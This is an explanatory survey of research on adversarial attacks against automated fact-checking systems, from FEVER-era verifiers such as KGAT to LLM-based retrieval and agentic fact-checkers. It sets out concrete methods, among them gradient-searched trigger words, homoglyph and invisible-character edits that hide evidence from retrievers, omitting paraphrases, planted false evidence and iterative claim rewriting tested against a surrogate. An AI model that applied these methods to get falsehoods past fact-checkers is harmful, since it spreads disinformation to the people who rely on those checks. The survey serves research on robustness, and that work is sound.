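# Adversarial attacks on fact verification systems and the models attackers must build

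## How automated fact verification works and what an attacker can change

An automated fact verification system takes a written claim, searches a collection of text such as Wikipedia or the open web for relevant passages, and returns a verdict that the passages support the claim, refute it, or do not settle it. Researchers in natural language processing took up the problem because false claims spread online faster than human fact-checkers can check them. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) described professional fact-checking as still mainly manual, with some organisations testing prototypes to assist their staff.

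The verdict depends on text that other people write, so someone who can change that text, or the wording of the claim, may be able to change the verdict without altering the software. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts published attacks by what the attacker alters: the claim, the evidence, or a claim and its evidence together as a misleading pair.

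The system under attack, called the victim, has two main parts. A retriever scores and ranks texts by their relevance to the claim. A verifier then judges whether the top-ranked texts support the claim, refute it or do neither. Researchers also call the verifier an entailment model, because it decides whether one text follows from another. An attacker may need their own retriever or verifier, and perhaps a generator, which is a model that writes or rewrites text. Some attacks need none of these models.

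### FEVER and its three verdicts

Much of the research on attacks uses a single dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which contains 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short factual claims based on random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence gave each claim one of three verdicts: Supported (SUP), Refuted (REF) or Not Enough Info (NEI). They also recorded the sentences that justified each SUP or REF verdict, but NEI claims have no recorded evidence.

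The REF label requires fairly strong evidence. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the guidelines advise against marking "Shakira is Canadian" as REF on that basis, since a person can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, the claim is NEI.

Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. A FEVER verdict reflects what Wikipedia contained in June 2017, when the project copied it.

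A typical FEVER claim has little evidence. Annotators marked more than one sentence as suitable evidence for only 31.75% of claims, and only 16.82% of claims require a reader to combine several sentences. The labels do miss some evidence. The regular annotators found 72.36% of what expert annotators found when searching all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. Still, an attacker who wants to disturb a FEVER verdict often has to deal with only one or two sentences. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) still uses FEVER, together with AVeriTeC, a newer collection of real-world claims.

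### One claim from search to verdict

In their main experiments, Abdelnabi and Fritz attack KGAT, the Kernel Graph Attention Network, which they chose because it was prominent and had public code that was easy to run. *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the model with the claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist."

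The system first retrieves documents. A parser extracts the phrases in the claim that might name something, such as "Al Jardine", and the system sends these phrases to Wikipedia's search interface to find candidate pages.

Sentence retrieval narrows those pages down. A ranking model compares each sentence with the claim and gives it a score, and the five best go forward. Liu and colleagues tried two rankers: an older neural network named ESIM, and one that they built on BERT, a pre-trained language model. For the Al Jardine claim, ESIM returned these five sentences, in paraphrase:

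1. Al Jardine is an American musician who co-founded the Beach Boys.
2. He is best known as the band's rhythm guitarist.
3. He released his first solo studio album in 2010.
4. He entered the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in 1988 with the Beach Boys.
5. Ray Jardine is an American rock climber.

The fifth sentence is about a different man, and the album and the Hall of Fame are irrelevant to the claim. Retrieving irrelevant text like this is normal. With the BERT ranker, about a quarter of the sentences retrieved for the test claims were annotated evidence, though the top five included 87.47% of the available evidence.

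Then comes the verdict. Sentence 1 gives the nationality but no instrument. Sentence 2 gives the instrument but identifies the man only as "he". The verifier has to put the two together. KGAT pairs each sentence, along with its page title, with the claim, and treats the five pairs as points in a graph in which every point connects to every other. Information passes along the connections, so that the model reads sentence 1 in the light of sentence 2. It then combines the results:

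P(y | c, D) = Σₚ P(y | c, eₚ, D) × P(eₚ | c, D)

Here c is the claim, D is the set of retrieved sentences, eₚ is one sentence in that set, and y is a possible verdict. The first factor is the probability of y based on eₚ, with the other sentences in D as context. The second is the weight of eₚ, and the weights of all the sentences add up to one. For the Al Jardine claim, the correct verdict is SUP.

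An attacker can exploit the formula by removing a sentence from D, so that it contributes nothing however decisive it would have been, or by adding a new sentence, which takes some of the weight away from the rest. KGAT's verifier also receives only the claim, the page title and the sentence as input, with no separate information about who wrote the sentence or how reliable the source is.

A verifier's accuracy depends heavily on retrieval. In the simple baseline system that Thorne and colleagues published with the dataset, the verifier chose the right label for 80.82% of development-set claims when it received the correct evidence sentences, but for 52.09% when it used the sentences the system retrieved. KGAT retrieves much better evidence, but its accuracy still depends on retrieval.

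KGAT also makes many mistakes when no one is attacking it. Its BERT version labelled 72.81% of test claims correctly and scored 69.40% on the stricter FEVER score, which also requires a complete set of correct evidence for SUP and REF claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran their attacks on the development set, where their copy of KGAT had an accuracy of 89.0% on SUP claims, 71.2% on REF claims and 72.4% on NEI claims before any attack. Those figures, rather than 100%, are the baseline for judging its accuracy after an attack.

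### Systems built on language models

More recent fact-checkers still find evidence and judge the claim in separate steps, but they replace the purpose-trained verifier with a large language model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. A RAG fact-checker puts the claim and the retrieved passages in a prompt and asks the model for a verdict, often with an explanation, called a justification. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a system with two modules, a retriever and a language model that writes out the evidence and the label. It scored 50.4% on the AVeriTeC test set, against 11% for the organisers' more elaborate baseline.

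AVeriTeC is a harder and more realistic test than FEVER. Its claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations, its evidence comes from Google searches, and it adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Systems now often retrieve larger units of text, too. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) credits its system's strong result in a 2025 competition largely to retrieving documents instead of single sentences.

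In agentic fact-checkers, the language model also plans the investigation. It splits a claim into sub-questions, writes search queries for each, reads the results and combines the partial answers. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A plain RAG system looks for text resembling the claim. An agentic one may also check what kind of source first published the letter, which leads it to Scoopertino, a website of made-up Apple news. A false article confirming the letter would not answer the question of where it was first published.

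Designs differ in how they split the work. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, writes out its sub-questions explicitly. The system in *DEFAME* (2024) has no fixed list and retrieves more evidence as needed. The agents in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) work from written reference files that include a four-tier ranking of sources and criteria for when to stop searching. An attacker has to anticipate more questions with these systems than with KGAT, and in some designs must also get past a check on where the text came from.

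### The attacker's aims and limits

Abdelnabi and Fritz describe an attacker who alters evidence along four dimensions: target, constraints, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's target is either camouflaging, which alters relevant evidence so that the system no longer finds or understands it, or planting, which introduces evidence that favours the attacker's verdict. One example is the claim "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk", about a television show. Wikipedia names a different comedian and a rapper as the hosts, so the correct verdict is REF (refuted). One camouflaging edit shortens the evidence to say only that a comedian and a rapper host the show. This is still true, but without the names the likely verdict becomes NEI (not enough information). A planted sentence names Yoo Jae Suk as the host and pushes the verdict towards SUP (supported). People have made both kinds of edit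 to Wikipedia by hand. Some deleted political scandals, and one editor changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

Camouflaging suits SUP and REF claims, since an NEI claim has no relevant evidence to hide. Planting is mostly useful for getting a REF or NEI claim accepted. To discredit a SUP claim by planting, the attacker must first choose a false alternative.

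Neither target requires the verifier to make an error. Once the names are removed from the Weekly Idol sentence, NEI is a correct reading of what is left. Much of the earlier work on adversarial text required an altered sentence to keep its original label, so that a changed verdict would expose an error in the model. Abdelnabi and Fritz dropped that requirement because people spreading disinformation need not follow it. A fall in accuracy under their attacks therefore includes both errors by the verifier and correct readings of corrupted text.

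Attackers face two kinds of constraint. The first is how much of the original information they must preserve, which may be all, part or none. On a closely moderated page, an attacker may only be able to make edits that add nothing new. The second is access to the collection. With replace access the attacker can overwrite existing evidence, and with add access they can only place new text beside it. Abdelnabi and Fritz acknowledge that the number of separate sources an attacker would have to reach is a further constraint in practice, but the experiments do not test it because FEVER has a single source.

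Capabilities are the models that the attacker must obtain or train. The scheme classifies attacks first by whether they need a retriever, a verifier, both or neither. It then classifies them by whether they need additional models, chiefly generators, and whether the attacker can use an off-the-shelf model as published or must fine-tune one (train it further on task data).

R_D and V_D denote the victim's retriever and verifier (D for defender), and R_A and V_A denote the attacker's. A surrogate is an attacker's model that stands in for the victim's. Some papers call it a "proxy".

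Knowledge, the fourth dimension, differs from capabilities because an attack may require a retriever without requiring the victim's retriever. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's model itself, so R_A = R_D. With black-box access, the attacker can at most query it. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested three cases for the retriever: the same model, a model of the same design trained from a different random start, and a model of a different design. They never assumed white-box access to the verifier. V_A was always trained to evaluate one sentence at a time, whereas V_D evaluates five together.

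The term "black-box" covers quite different situations. In *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has no access to the victim's retriever or language model and can only insert passages into its collection. The attacker in Fact2Fiction cannot see inside the victim either, but submits the claim beforehand and reads both the verdict and the justification. This attacker therefore learns what the system based its reasoning on and is much better informed about that claim.

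The attacker's knowledge also includes data, because a surrogate must be trained on labelled claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume the attacker has either the victim's full training set or a random part of it. This assumption is mild for FEVER, which anyone can download, but it would be strong for a verifier that a company trains on private data.

### Three jobs for a model

A model can find the evidence that matters, predict the verdict, or write the text.

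FEVER annotates evidence only for its own claims, so an attacker with a new claim must find the sentences that will determine the verdict. R_A estimates which sentences these are by ranking candidates. After editing a sentence, the attacker can use R_A's scores again to estimate whether it would still rank highly enough for the victim system to retrieve it.

The attacker can use V_A to predict the verdict on a sentence before publishing it. V_A can also help find the words that most affect the verdict: the attacker masks a word and measures how far the probability of the correct verdict falls. The generator writes the text, which can range from a paraphrase of one sentence to a whole article.

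An attack's method determines which of these jobs it involves. An attack that edits existing evidence has to find that evidence first, while one that adds new text may not need to search. An attack that swaps characters by rule doesn't need a generator. The examples below use between zero and three models.

| Attack | Finding | Predicting | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling words in the claim by a fixed rule | none | none | none |
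| Hiding evidence with look-alike characters, guided by retrieval scores | R_A | none | none |
| Composing a false article from the claim | none | none | off-the-shelf generator |
| Paraphrasing evidence so that the key detail disappears | R_A | none | off-the-shelf paraphraser |
| Writing several supporting sentences and keeping the most convincing | none | V_A | fine-tuned generator |
| Rewriting contradictory evidence to agree with the claim | R_A | V_A | fine-tuned generator |

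Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues include the misspelling attack in their catalogue of claim attacks. Du, Bosselut and Manning introduced the article attack in 2022, and Abdelnabi and Fritz describe the other four.

Some of these requirements are optional. The attack that writes supporting sentences can run without V_A by using whatever the generator produces. With V_A, the attacker can filter the output by generating many candidate texts and keeping the one that V_A scores best. The paraphrasing attack also filters candidates, but it uses R_A and keeps the one that ranks lowest. That attack therefore uses the retriever twice, first to find the sentence and then to choose its replacement.

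Attackers can also use general-purpose tools in place of purpose-built components. Wu and colleagues collect likely evidence through ordinary web search, then have one language model write the false passage and another give a trial verdict. Their attacker still has to do all three tasks but doesn't train a retriever or a verifier for fact-checking, only a small classifier that sorts the collected passages by stance.

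A person can do all three by hand for a single claim, as the Wikipedia editors did. An attacker needs models to cover many claims, or to estimate in advance whether the altered text will work on a system they cannot inspect.

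## Attacks that change the claim

The claim is the easiest text for an attacker to change, because whoever posts or submits it chooses its wording and doesn't have to edit Wikipedia or publish a false article. An attacker can reword a false claim until a fact-checking system accepts it, or reword a true one until the system rejects it. Some of these attacks need no model, while others combine four or more.

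### Rewriting by rule

Annotators who write thousands of short claims reuse the same phrasings. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) suspected that verifiers had learned these phrasings along with the task. They counted the most frequent word pairs in FEVER's training claims, such as "is a", "was born" and "directed by". They then wrote 65 rules that turn these patterns into less familiar wordings, so the attack uses no model and makes no queries to the verifier.

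Of the 65 rules, 23 keep the meaning of the claim and 42 negate it. For example, one FEVER claim is that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. It is labelled refuted (REF) because Wikipedia names Peter Yates as the director. A meaning-preserving rule changes the claim to "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is still REF. A negating rule inserts "not", which makes the new claim supported (SUP). In both cases the label follows from the rule and the evidence stays the same, so no one has to annotate the new claim.

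The rules matched 2,708 development-set claims and produced 29,495 new ones. Thorne and Vlachos tested six systems on the new claims (two versions of the FEVER baseline and the four best entries in the first FEVER competition). Accuracy fell by 11.32 to 29.16 percentage points. Athene's fell the most, from 67.96% to 38.80%, on a set where guessing would give about 33%. The two baselines' accuracy fell the least, but they had been right only about half the time before the attack. When their verifiers received the correct evidence, both baselines lost about 20 points.

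Most of the damage occurred in the verifier. The rules largely reorder words and add common ones, which makes little difference to a retriever that matches keywords. The exception was Papelo, another competition system, which used an entailment model to choose its sentences. The share of the correct evidence it found fell from 68.72% to 48.49%.

Negating claims usually lowered verifiers' scores more than rewording them. Given correct evidence, one baseline verifier lost 11.89 points on reworded claims, 32.06 on simple negations, and 39.65 on claims that a rule had both reworded and negated. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that verifiers rely on the words a claim shares with its evidence, and adding "not" barely changes that overlap. But this weakness is of limited use to someone who wants to spread a particular falsehood, because negating a false claim makes it true. The relevant losses for that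 attacker are those from the meaning-preserving rules, which ranged from 8.53 to 28.28 points across the six systems.

### Valid claims and the FEVER 2.0 score

A rewritten claim can only count as a successful attack if someone knows its correct label. Without the label, a changed verdict could be an error or the right answer to a different claim. The label also matters to an attacker who wants a false claim accepted, because if the rewording makes the claim true, the system may well return SUP without endorsing a falsehood. Attacks on evidence avoid this problem because they leave the claim unchanged.

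The FEVER 2.0 competition made validity part of the score. "Builders" supplied fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" then tried to repair the weaknesses. Each breaker submitted equal numbers of SUP, REF and NEI claims, with labels and evidence. The organisers limited the size of a submission so that people could check the claims by hand. Thorne and Vlachos define the score in two steps:

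Potency = the average, over all systems, of (1 − FEVER score on the accepted claims)

Adjusted potency = (accepted claims / submitted claims) × potency

A breaker loses points for claims that are ungrammatical or have the wrong label. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019) presents this penalty as a correction to earlier practice, which often ignored whether the adversarial examples were correct.

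Thorne and Vlachos scored a sample submission of 1,000 claims generated by rules. Its potency was 62.58% and its adjusted potency was 56.32%. Unmodified FEVER claims had an adjusted potency of 44.12%, because the systems make many mistakes even without an attack, so the rules added about 12 percentage points.

The adjustment used an acceptance rate of 90%, from a manual inspection of 300 claims. Of the 30 that failed, 21 used "it" for a person. However, the inspectors were checking for bad grammar, so the correctness of the labels depended on the rules. At least one rule is doubtful, because it replaces "an American" with a phrase about originating outside the United States and treats the result as a negation, although an immigrant can be American.

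### Searching for trigger words

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, looked for universal triggers, single words that change the verdict on many different claims when placed in front of them. They attacked a verifier they had built by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on FEVER. The attack depends on their white-box access to this verifier.

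Trying every word in the vocabulary on every claim would take too long, so the method uses the verifier's gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how a small change in those numbers would affect the loss, which is low when the model favours the verdict that the attacker wants. Starting from an arbitrary trigger t, the search picks the word w that minimises

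(e_w − e_t)ᵀ ∇L

Here e_w and e_t are the embeddings of words w and t, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e_t, averaged over many claims. The product estimates how much the loss would change if w replaced t, so one set of gradients is enough to rank the whole vocabulary.

The triggers lowered the verifier's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three verdicts equal weight, from 0.866 to 0.602 on average. Triggers meant to turn SUP into REF lowered the score on SUP claims from 0.938 to 0.060. But 8 of the 18 leading triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Putting one of these in front of a true claim tends to make it false, in which case REF is the correct verdict.

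To prevent this, Atanasova and colleagues added a second model, which scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. Their abstract describes an entailment objective, but the method uses a similarity model. The search now had to find words that misled the verifier while keeping the claim close to the original. With this change, only one of the 18 leading triggers was a negation, and the average macro F1 under attack rose to 0.763. For SUP to REF, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.702, so most of that attack's apparent success had probably come from reversing the claim's meaning.

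Putting a trigger in front of a claim still produces an odd sentence, so the third model, GPT-2, writes a whole new claim from a piece of evidence and a list of five triggers. Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each verdict. A fourth model, trained to judge entailment on a different dataset, discarded claims that did not seem to have the intended verdict. The verifier's macro F1 on 156 of the resulting claims was 0.635.

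The filter was unreliable. When people labelled the 156 claims, their labels matched the intended ones with a macro F1 of only 60.7 out of 100. Atanasova and colleagues appear to have scored the verifier against the human labels, since they aimed for 52 claims per verdict but report results for 67 SUP, 28 REF and 61 NEI claims. If so, the verifier's errors are real only because people corrected the labels. An attacker without annotators would often not know whether a claim was true.

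GPT-2 also writes a new claim rather than disguising one the attacker already has. Given a sentence that places Uganda in the African Great Lakes region, it wrote that Uganda "is against" the region. Such claims can expose weaknesses in a verifier but do not help an attacker get a particular falsehood accepted.

### Conversational wording and small edits

A generator can also rewrite an existing claim in a different style. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, fine-tuned BART, a language model suited to rewriting text, to turn FEVER claims into conversational English. One retriever, which looks up pages through Wikipedia's search interface as KGAT does, had 90% recall on the original claims and 72.2% on the rewritten ones.

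The effect on verifiers seems smaller. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model make similar informal rewrites and gave three verifiers the correct evidence. On FEVER, their RoBERTa verifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 90.1%, and two larger models lost two or three points. Conversational wording may therefore matter mainly because it makes the evidence harder to find.

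*FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) returned to attacks that need no model. It applied 16 kinds of small edit to FEVER claims, including swapped letters, repeated words, numbers written out as words, and look-alike characters. The words to edit were chosen at random, without querying the victim models. The victims were a fine-tuned BERT verifier and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma). All four received the evidence along with the claim.

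Accuracy varied greatly with the edit. With six worked examples in its prompt, Mistral correctly labelled 83.82% of the original claims, 81.87% of those with contractions introduced, 74.63% of those with adjacent letters swapped, and 42.98% under the heavier of two settings for replacing letters with digits and symbols, as in "M3xican". BERT's accuracy fell from 94.01% on the original claims to 71.94% with swapped letters and 48.65% with the heavier symbol replacement.

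Some of the smaller losses may be partly due to a formatting difference common to all the edited claims. Against BERT, contracting words, expanding contractions, writing out numbers and replacing adjectives with synonyms all had success rates of about 13%, although many claims contain little that any of these edits could change. Several of the published examples also have stray spaces around punctuation.

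Random edits can also change a claim's meaning. In one example, a letter-swapping attack turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a garbled claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma changed their verdict from "supported" to "refuted", which was arguably correct. In the main text of their paper, Mamta and Cocarascu don't report checking whether the edits preserved meaning, so their success rates may include more cases like this.

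### Persuasive wording

Propaganda often relies on slogans, appeals to popularity or vague language. Leite and colleagues took 23 such techniques from an existing classification and had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, rewrite each claim using each technique. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables.

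An annotator labelled 30 rewrites per technique against the evidence, without seeing the original claims. Leite and colleagues then dropped the eight of 23 techniques whose rewrites kept the correct label 80% of the time or less. Only 6.67% of the rewrites that appealed to fear kept it, because nearly all of them had become impossible to verify. Among the sampled rewrites from the remaining 15 techniques, 90.22% kept the correct label, 8.22% had become unverifiable and 1.56% had the opposite label.

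Leite and colleagues compared two attackers. The blind attacker picks one of the 15 techniques at random without querying the verifier. The oracle attacker runs all 15 versions of a claim through the verifier and keeps the one with the highest probability of a wrong verdict. This requires 15 queries per claim and a verifier that reveals its probabilities.

When given the correct evidence, the RoBERTa verifier's accuracy on FEVER fell from 94.3% to 76.4% under the blind attack and to 16.4% under the oracle attack. The Llama and Mistral verifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy. Replacing words with synonyms, the most effective older attack in the comparison, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy only to 84.5%.

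The blind attack is much better at discrediting true claims than at getting false ones accepted. On FEVER, it changed the verdict on 39.2% of the true claims that RoBERTa had judged correctly, but on only 7.0% of the false ones. The oracle attacker got 75.9% of the false claims accepted. Someone trying to spread a falsehood therefore gains far more from being able to query the verifier than from using a random technique.

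An attacker who chooses a good technique can use fewer of those queries. Obfuscation, which makes a claim vaguer, got 38% of false FEVER claims past the verifier on its own. It also made the evidence harder to find, cutting recall among the top five pages by 53 percentage points for BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and by 42 points for Contriever, a neural retriever that compares embeddings. In one case, obfuscation changed a claim that a bird's eggs incubate for 50 days to "about a month and a half", when the evidence gave about 30 days. The rewritten claim is still false, but it no longer gives the exact figure that the evidence would contradict.

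The oracle figures are probably too high. If about one rewrite in ten fails to keep its label, and the failures are independent, roughly four claims in five have at least one faulty version among their 15. An attacker who picks the version whose verdict looks most wrong may often pick a faulty one. The verifiers could also return only true or false, so neither verdict was correct for a rewrite that had become unverifiable. Leite and colleagues describe the oracle attack as an upper bound.

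### Attacking a system that searches the web

The attacks above mostly target verifiers that already have the right evidence, or retrievers that search a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A fact-checker that searches the open web first has to turn the claim into search queries, so the claim's wording affects every later step. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ways to rewrite claims to attack such systems. Rare synonyms, or descriptions in place of names, make searches less effective. Irrelevant but true statements and double negatives complicate the reasoning. Indirect references to people or places can turn one lookup into several.

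The attack rewrites a claim by trial and error, testing each attempt on a surrogate, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. Another copy of GPT-4o writes a candidate claim, and the surrogate returns a verdict and a justification. The attack program compares these with the results for the original claim and checks whether the meaning has changed. It then continues, tries a different strategy or stops, with a limit of ten rounds per claim. The real target receives only the finished claim.

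Ou and colleagues used 1,642 real-world claims, about half of them true. The surrogate's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%. It had started so high partly because it often found published fact-checks of the same claims. Ou and colleagues then gave the rewritten claims to three other systems, and compared the results with four of the small edits from *FactEval*:

| Target system | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | ASR | ASR of the small edits |
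|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 4.3–8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 6.7–12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 5.8–8.9% |

Guessing would give about 50% on these claims, so LEMMA and DEFAME were only slightly better than chance after the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was 36.6% on the surrogate and lower on all three targets, but most of the effect carried over to DEFAME. The range for HiSS leaves out the edit that replaces letters with digits and symbols. HiSS refused to judge many of the claims edited this way because they were unclear.

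Ou and colleagues used two models to check whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning. During the search, a rewrite had to score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and each version had to entail the other. For the final results, they lowered the threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions did not contradict each other. People reviewed the rewrites that passed only the looser test.

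Checking the meaning of rewrites during the search made the attack more effective. Without this check, the surrogate changed its verdict slightly more often, on 43.3% of claims instead of 42.1%, but the share of claims with both a changed verdict and an acceptable meaning fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. Skipping the model that does the checking saves an attacker some computation, but without it, nearly half of the changed verdicts came from rewrites that failed the final check, compared with about one in eight when the check ran throughout.

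### How often the claim itself has changed

These checks suggest that many altered verdicts are not mistakes by the verifier. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this directly by having annotators judge 420 language-model rewrites of FEVER claims. They found 217 of them, just over half, to be invalid. In one example, the original claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. The language model was supposed to disguise the false date, but it replaced it with 2007 and invented a rumour about 2005. A verifier that no longer refutes the rewritten claim may be responding to the correct date.

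Cen's count of 217 includes rewrites that contradicted themselves or added unrelated facts. Some of those could keep their original label, so the figure does not mean that a new verdict would have been correct in half of all cases.

Cen then built an automatic check that breaks a claim into statements with a subject, a relation, an object and an optional modifier such as a date. It rejects a rewrite if one of these parts changes while the other three stay the same, and lowers the score for other kinds of corruption. In the test, language models prompted to imitate earlier attacks rewrote REF claims that a fine-tuned Llama verifier had judged correctly. With Mistral-7B as the generator, the success rate of one style-based attack fell from 55.79% to 33.50% after the check. With GPT-4 it fell from 8.16% to 6.25%. GPT-4 changed the claims less and misled the verifier much less often, even after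 allowing for invalid rewrites.

These corrections are approximate because the check makes errors. It detected 82.3% of the cases in which annotators saw a changed relation, but only 61.1% of the internal contradictions. The size of the correction also depended on the attack. When Qwen2.5-32B left information out of claims, the correction lowered the success rate only from 55.50% to 52.00%.

The studies also differ in what a rewrite must preserve. Leite and colleagues require the same label, so "holiday season" can replace "Thanksgiving" as long as the claim remains false. Cen requires the same proposition and would probably reject that substitution. The stricter test that Ou and colleagues used during their search would probably reject it too, since a vague statement does not entail a specific one, but their final test might accept it. Keeping the label is enough to show that a verifier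 has made an error. An attacker who needs people to believe a specific date or name must also preserve the proposition, and every study that measured success rates for this found them to be lower.

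## The attacker's retriever

An attacker who edits evidence can use a surrogate retriever first to find the relevant sentences and then to estimate whether the victim system would still retrieve them after the edits. How well the surrogate works for either task depends on how it was trained to score text.

### How a retriever learns to rank

KGAT ranks sentences with a BERT model. According to Liu and colleagues, the model takes the claim and one sentence as a single input. BERT produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and for a marker at the start of the input. A final layer turns the marker's numbers into a score, R(x, c), for sentence x and claim c.

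The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by comparing good examples with bad ones. The good example is a gold sentence, one that FEVER's annotators recorded as evidence for the claim, and the bad one is a random sentence. A pairwise loss penalises the model unless the gold sentence scores clearly higher. A common form is

loss = max(0, m − R(x⁺, c) + R(x⁻, c))

Here x⁺ is the gold sentence, x⁻ is the random one, and m is the margin by which the gold sentence should outscore the random one. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. Once the gap reaches the margin, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

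An attacker can train R_A in the same way. FEVER's training set has about 110,000 SUP and REF claims with recorded evidence, and random sentences are easy to collect. On the development set, KGAT's BERT ranker placed 94.37% of the gold evidence in the top five, compared with 86.72% for the older ESIM ranker.

The score measures relevance, not agreement, because training treats sentences that refute a claim the same as sentences that support it. An attacker therefore can't use R_A to predict which verdict a sentence will produce. Random sentences are also easy to reject because most share few words with the claim, so a model can classify many pairs correctly by word overlap alone. This may be why Abdelnabi and Fritz found that their retriever could give a lot of weight to shared words like "is".

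### Finding the sentences to edit

To attack a new claim, the attacker scores the sentences on the relevant pages and edits the highest-scoring ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz used no gold labels at this stage and edited at most five sentences per claim.

They also tested how much the attack depends on the top-ranked sentence. Without an attack, KGAT was right on about 80% of SUP and REF claims. Disrupting only the top-ranked sentence with invisible-character edits lowered accuracy to 53.7%, and disrupting all five lowered it to 45.0%, so a single sentence accounted for about three quarters of the drop. They used a verifier to guide the edits, but used the retriever to choose which sentences to edit. The top sentence mattered this much partly because most claims in FEVER have very little evidence. For a claim with many independent sources, an attacker would have more to find and alter.

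An ordinary search engine could also find these sentences, but it can't show how an unpublished rewording would rank. To find that out, the attacker needs a model they can run themselves.

### Hiding a sentence with look-alike characters

Two camouflaging attacks need no verifier. The first changes how a sentence is stored without changing how it looks. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look nearly identical on screen but have different character codes. BERT splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a name with one substituted character may become an "unknown" token or a string of unrelated fragments. Related edits insert invisible characters, or control codes that reorder or delete the displayed text.

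The attacker has to choose which characters to change. Abdelnabi and Fritz choose the version of the sentence with the lowest retrieval score:

x* = argmin R_A(x, c)

The search covers every version x within a fixed number of changes of the original. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate edits, combines them and retains those that score lowest. This requires only R_A's scores, not its internal calculations. Because the full experiment involved more than 90,000 claim-sentence pairs, Abdelnabi and Fritz stopped each search after at most three rounds, while the original method allowed ten. A longer search might have done more damage.

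The table shows the results on KGAT for this attack and for the paraphrasing attack described below. The attacker used the same retriever as the victim, so every edited sentence had been in the victim's top five before the edit.

| Attack | SUP accuracy | REF accuracy | Edited sentences still retrieved | Changed verdicts that became NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – | – |
| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0% | 54.3% | 54.4% | 83.8% |
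| Look-alike characters, up to 5 changes | 62.3% | 60.5% | 31.5% | 88.9% |
| Look-alike characters, up to 12 changes | 25.9% | 42.6% | 16.5% | 90.1% |

With up to 12 changes, five out of six edited sentences dropped out of the top five, and KGAT was right on only about a quarter of SUP claims. Most edits changed words that the sentence shared with the claim, such as the name of its subject. Some changed prepositions, which wasted part of a small budget. A verifier-guided version did more damage with five changes.

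The original sentence is still on the Wikipedia page, but a reader who relies on the system to find the evidence may never see it.

REF accuracy fell less than SUP accuracy under both attacks. The same was true of every camouflaging attack Abdelnabi and Fritz tried, including those guided by a verifier, so the retriever probably isn't the reason. KGAT may partly recognise false claims from their wording, which changing the evidence would not alter.

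### Paraphrases that leave out the fact

The second attack, omitting paraphrase, removes the information for human readers as well. It relies on paraphrases and summaries often leaving something out. Abdelnabi and Fritz use an off-the-shelf version of PEGASUS, a summarisation model, that others had fine-tuned for paraphrasing. For each of the top-ranked sentences, PEGASUS generates 20 paraphrases without seeing the claim. R_A then scores all 20 against the claim, and the attacker keeps the one that ranks lowest. The objective is the same as before, but the attacker now chooses from 20 fluent sentences.

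One published example of the attack starts with the false claim that Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. The Wikipedia sentence gives his birth name, Shane Lee Lindstrom, along with his date of birth, stage name, nationality, profession and home town. The attack selected the paraphrase "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario." This is true, but it omits his birth name and so no longer contradicts the claim. If the system has no other evidence, "not enough information" (NEI) is the correct verdict.

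The paraphrase still names Murda Beatz, so it could easily remain one of the five most relevant sentences. This seems common, since the victim still retrieved 54.4% of the sentences edited this way. The attack can therefore succeed even when the victim retrieves the sentence, provided the sentence no longer shows whether the claim is true. In effect, the attack uses R_A as a rough test of whether a paraphrase has lost the relevant detail.

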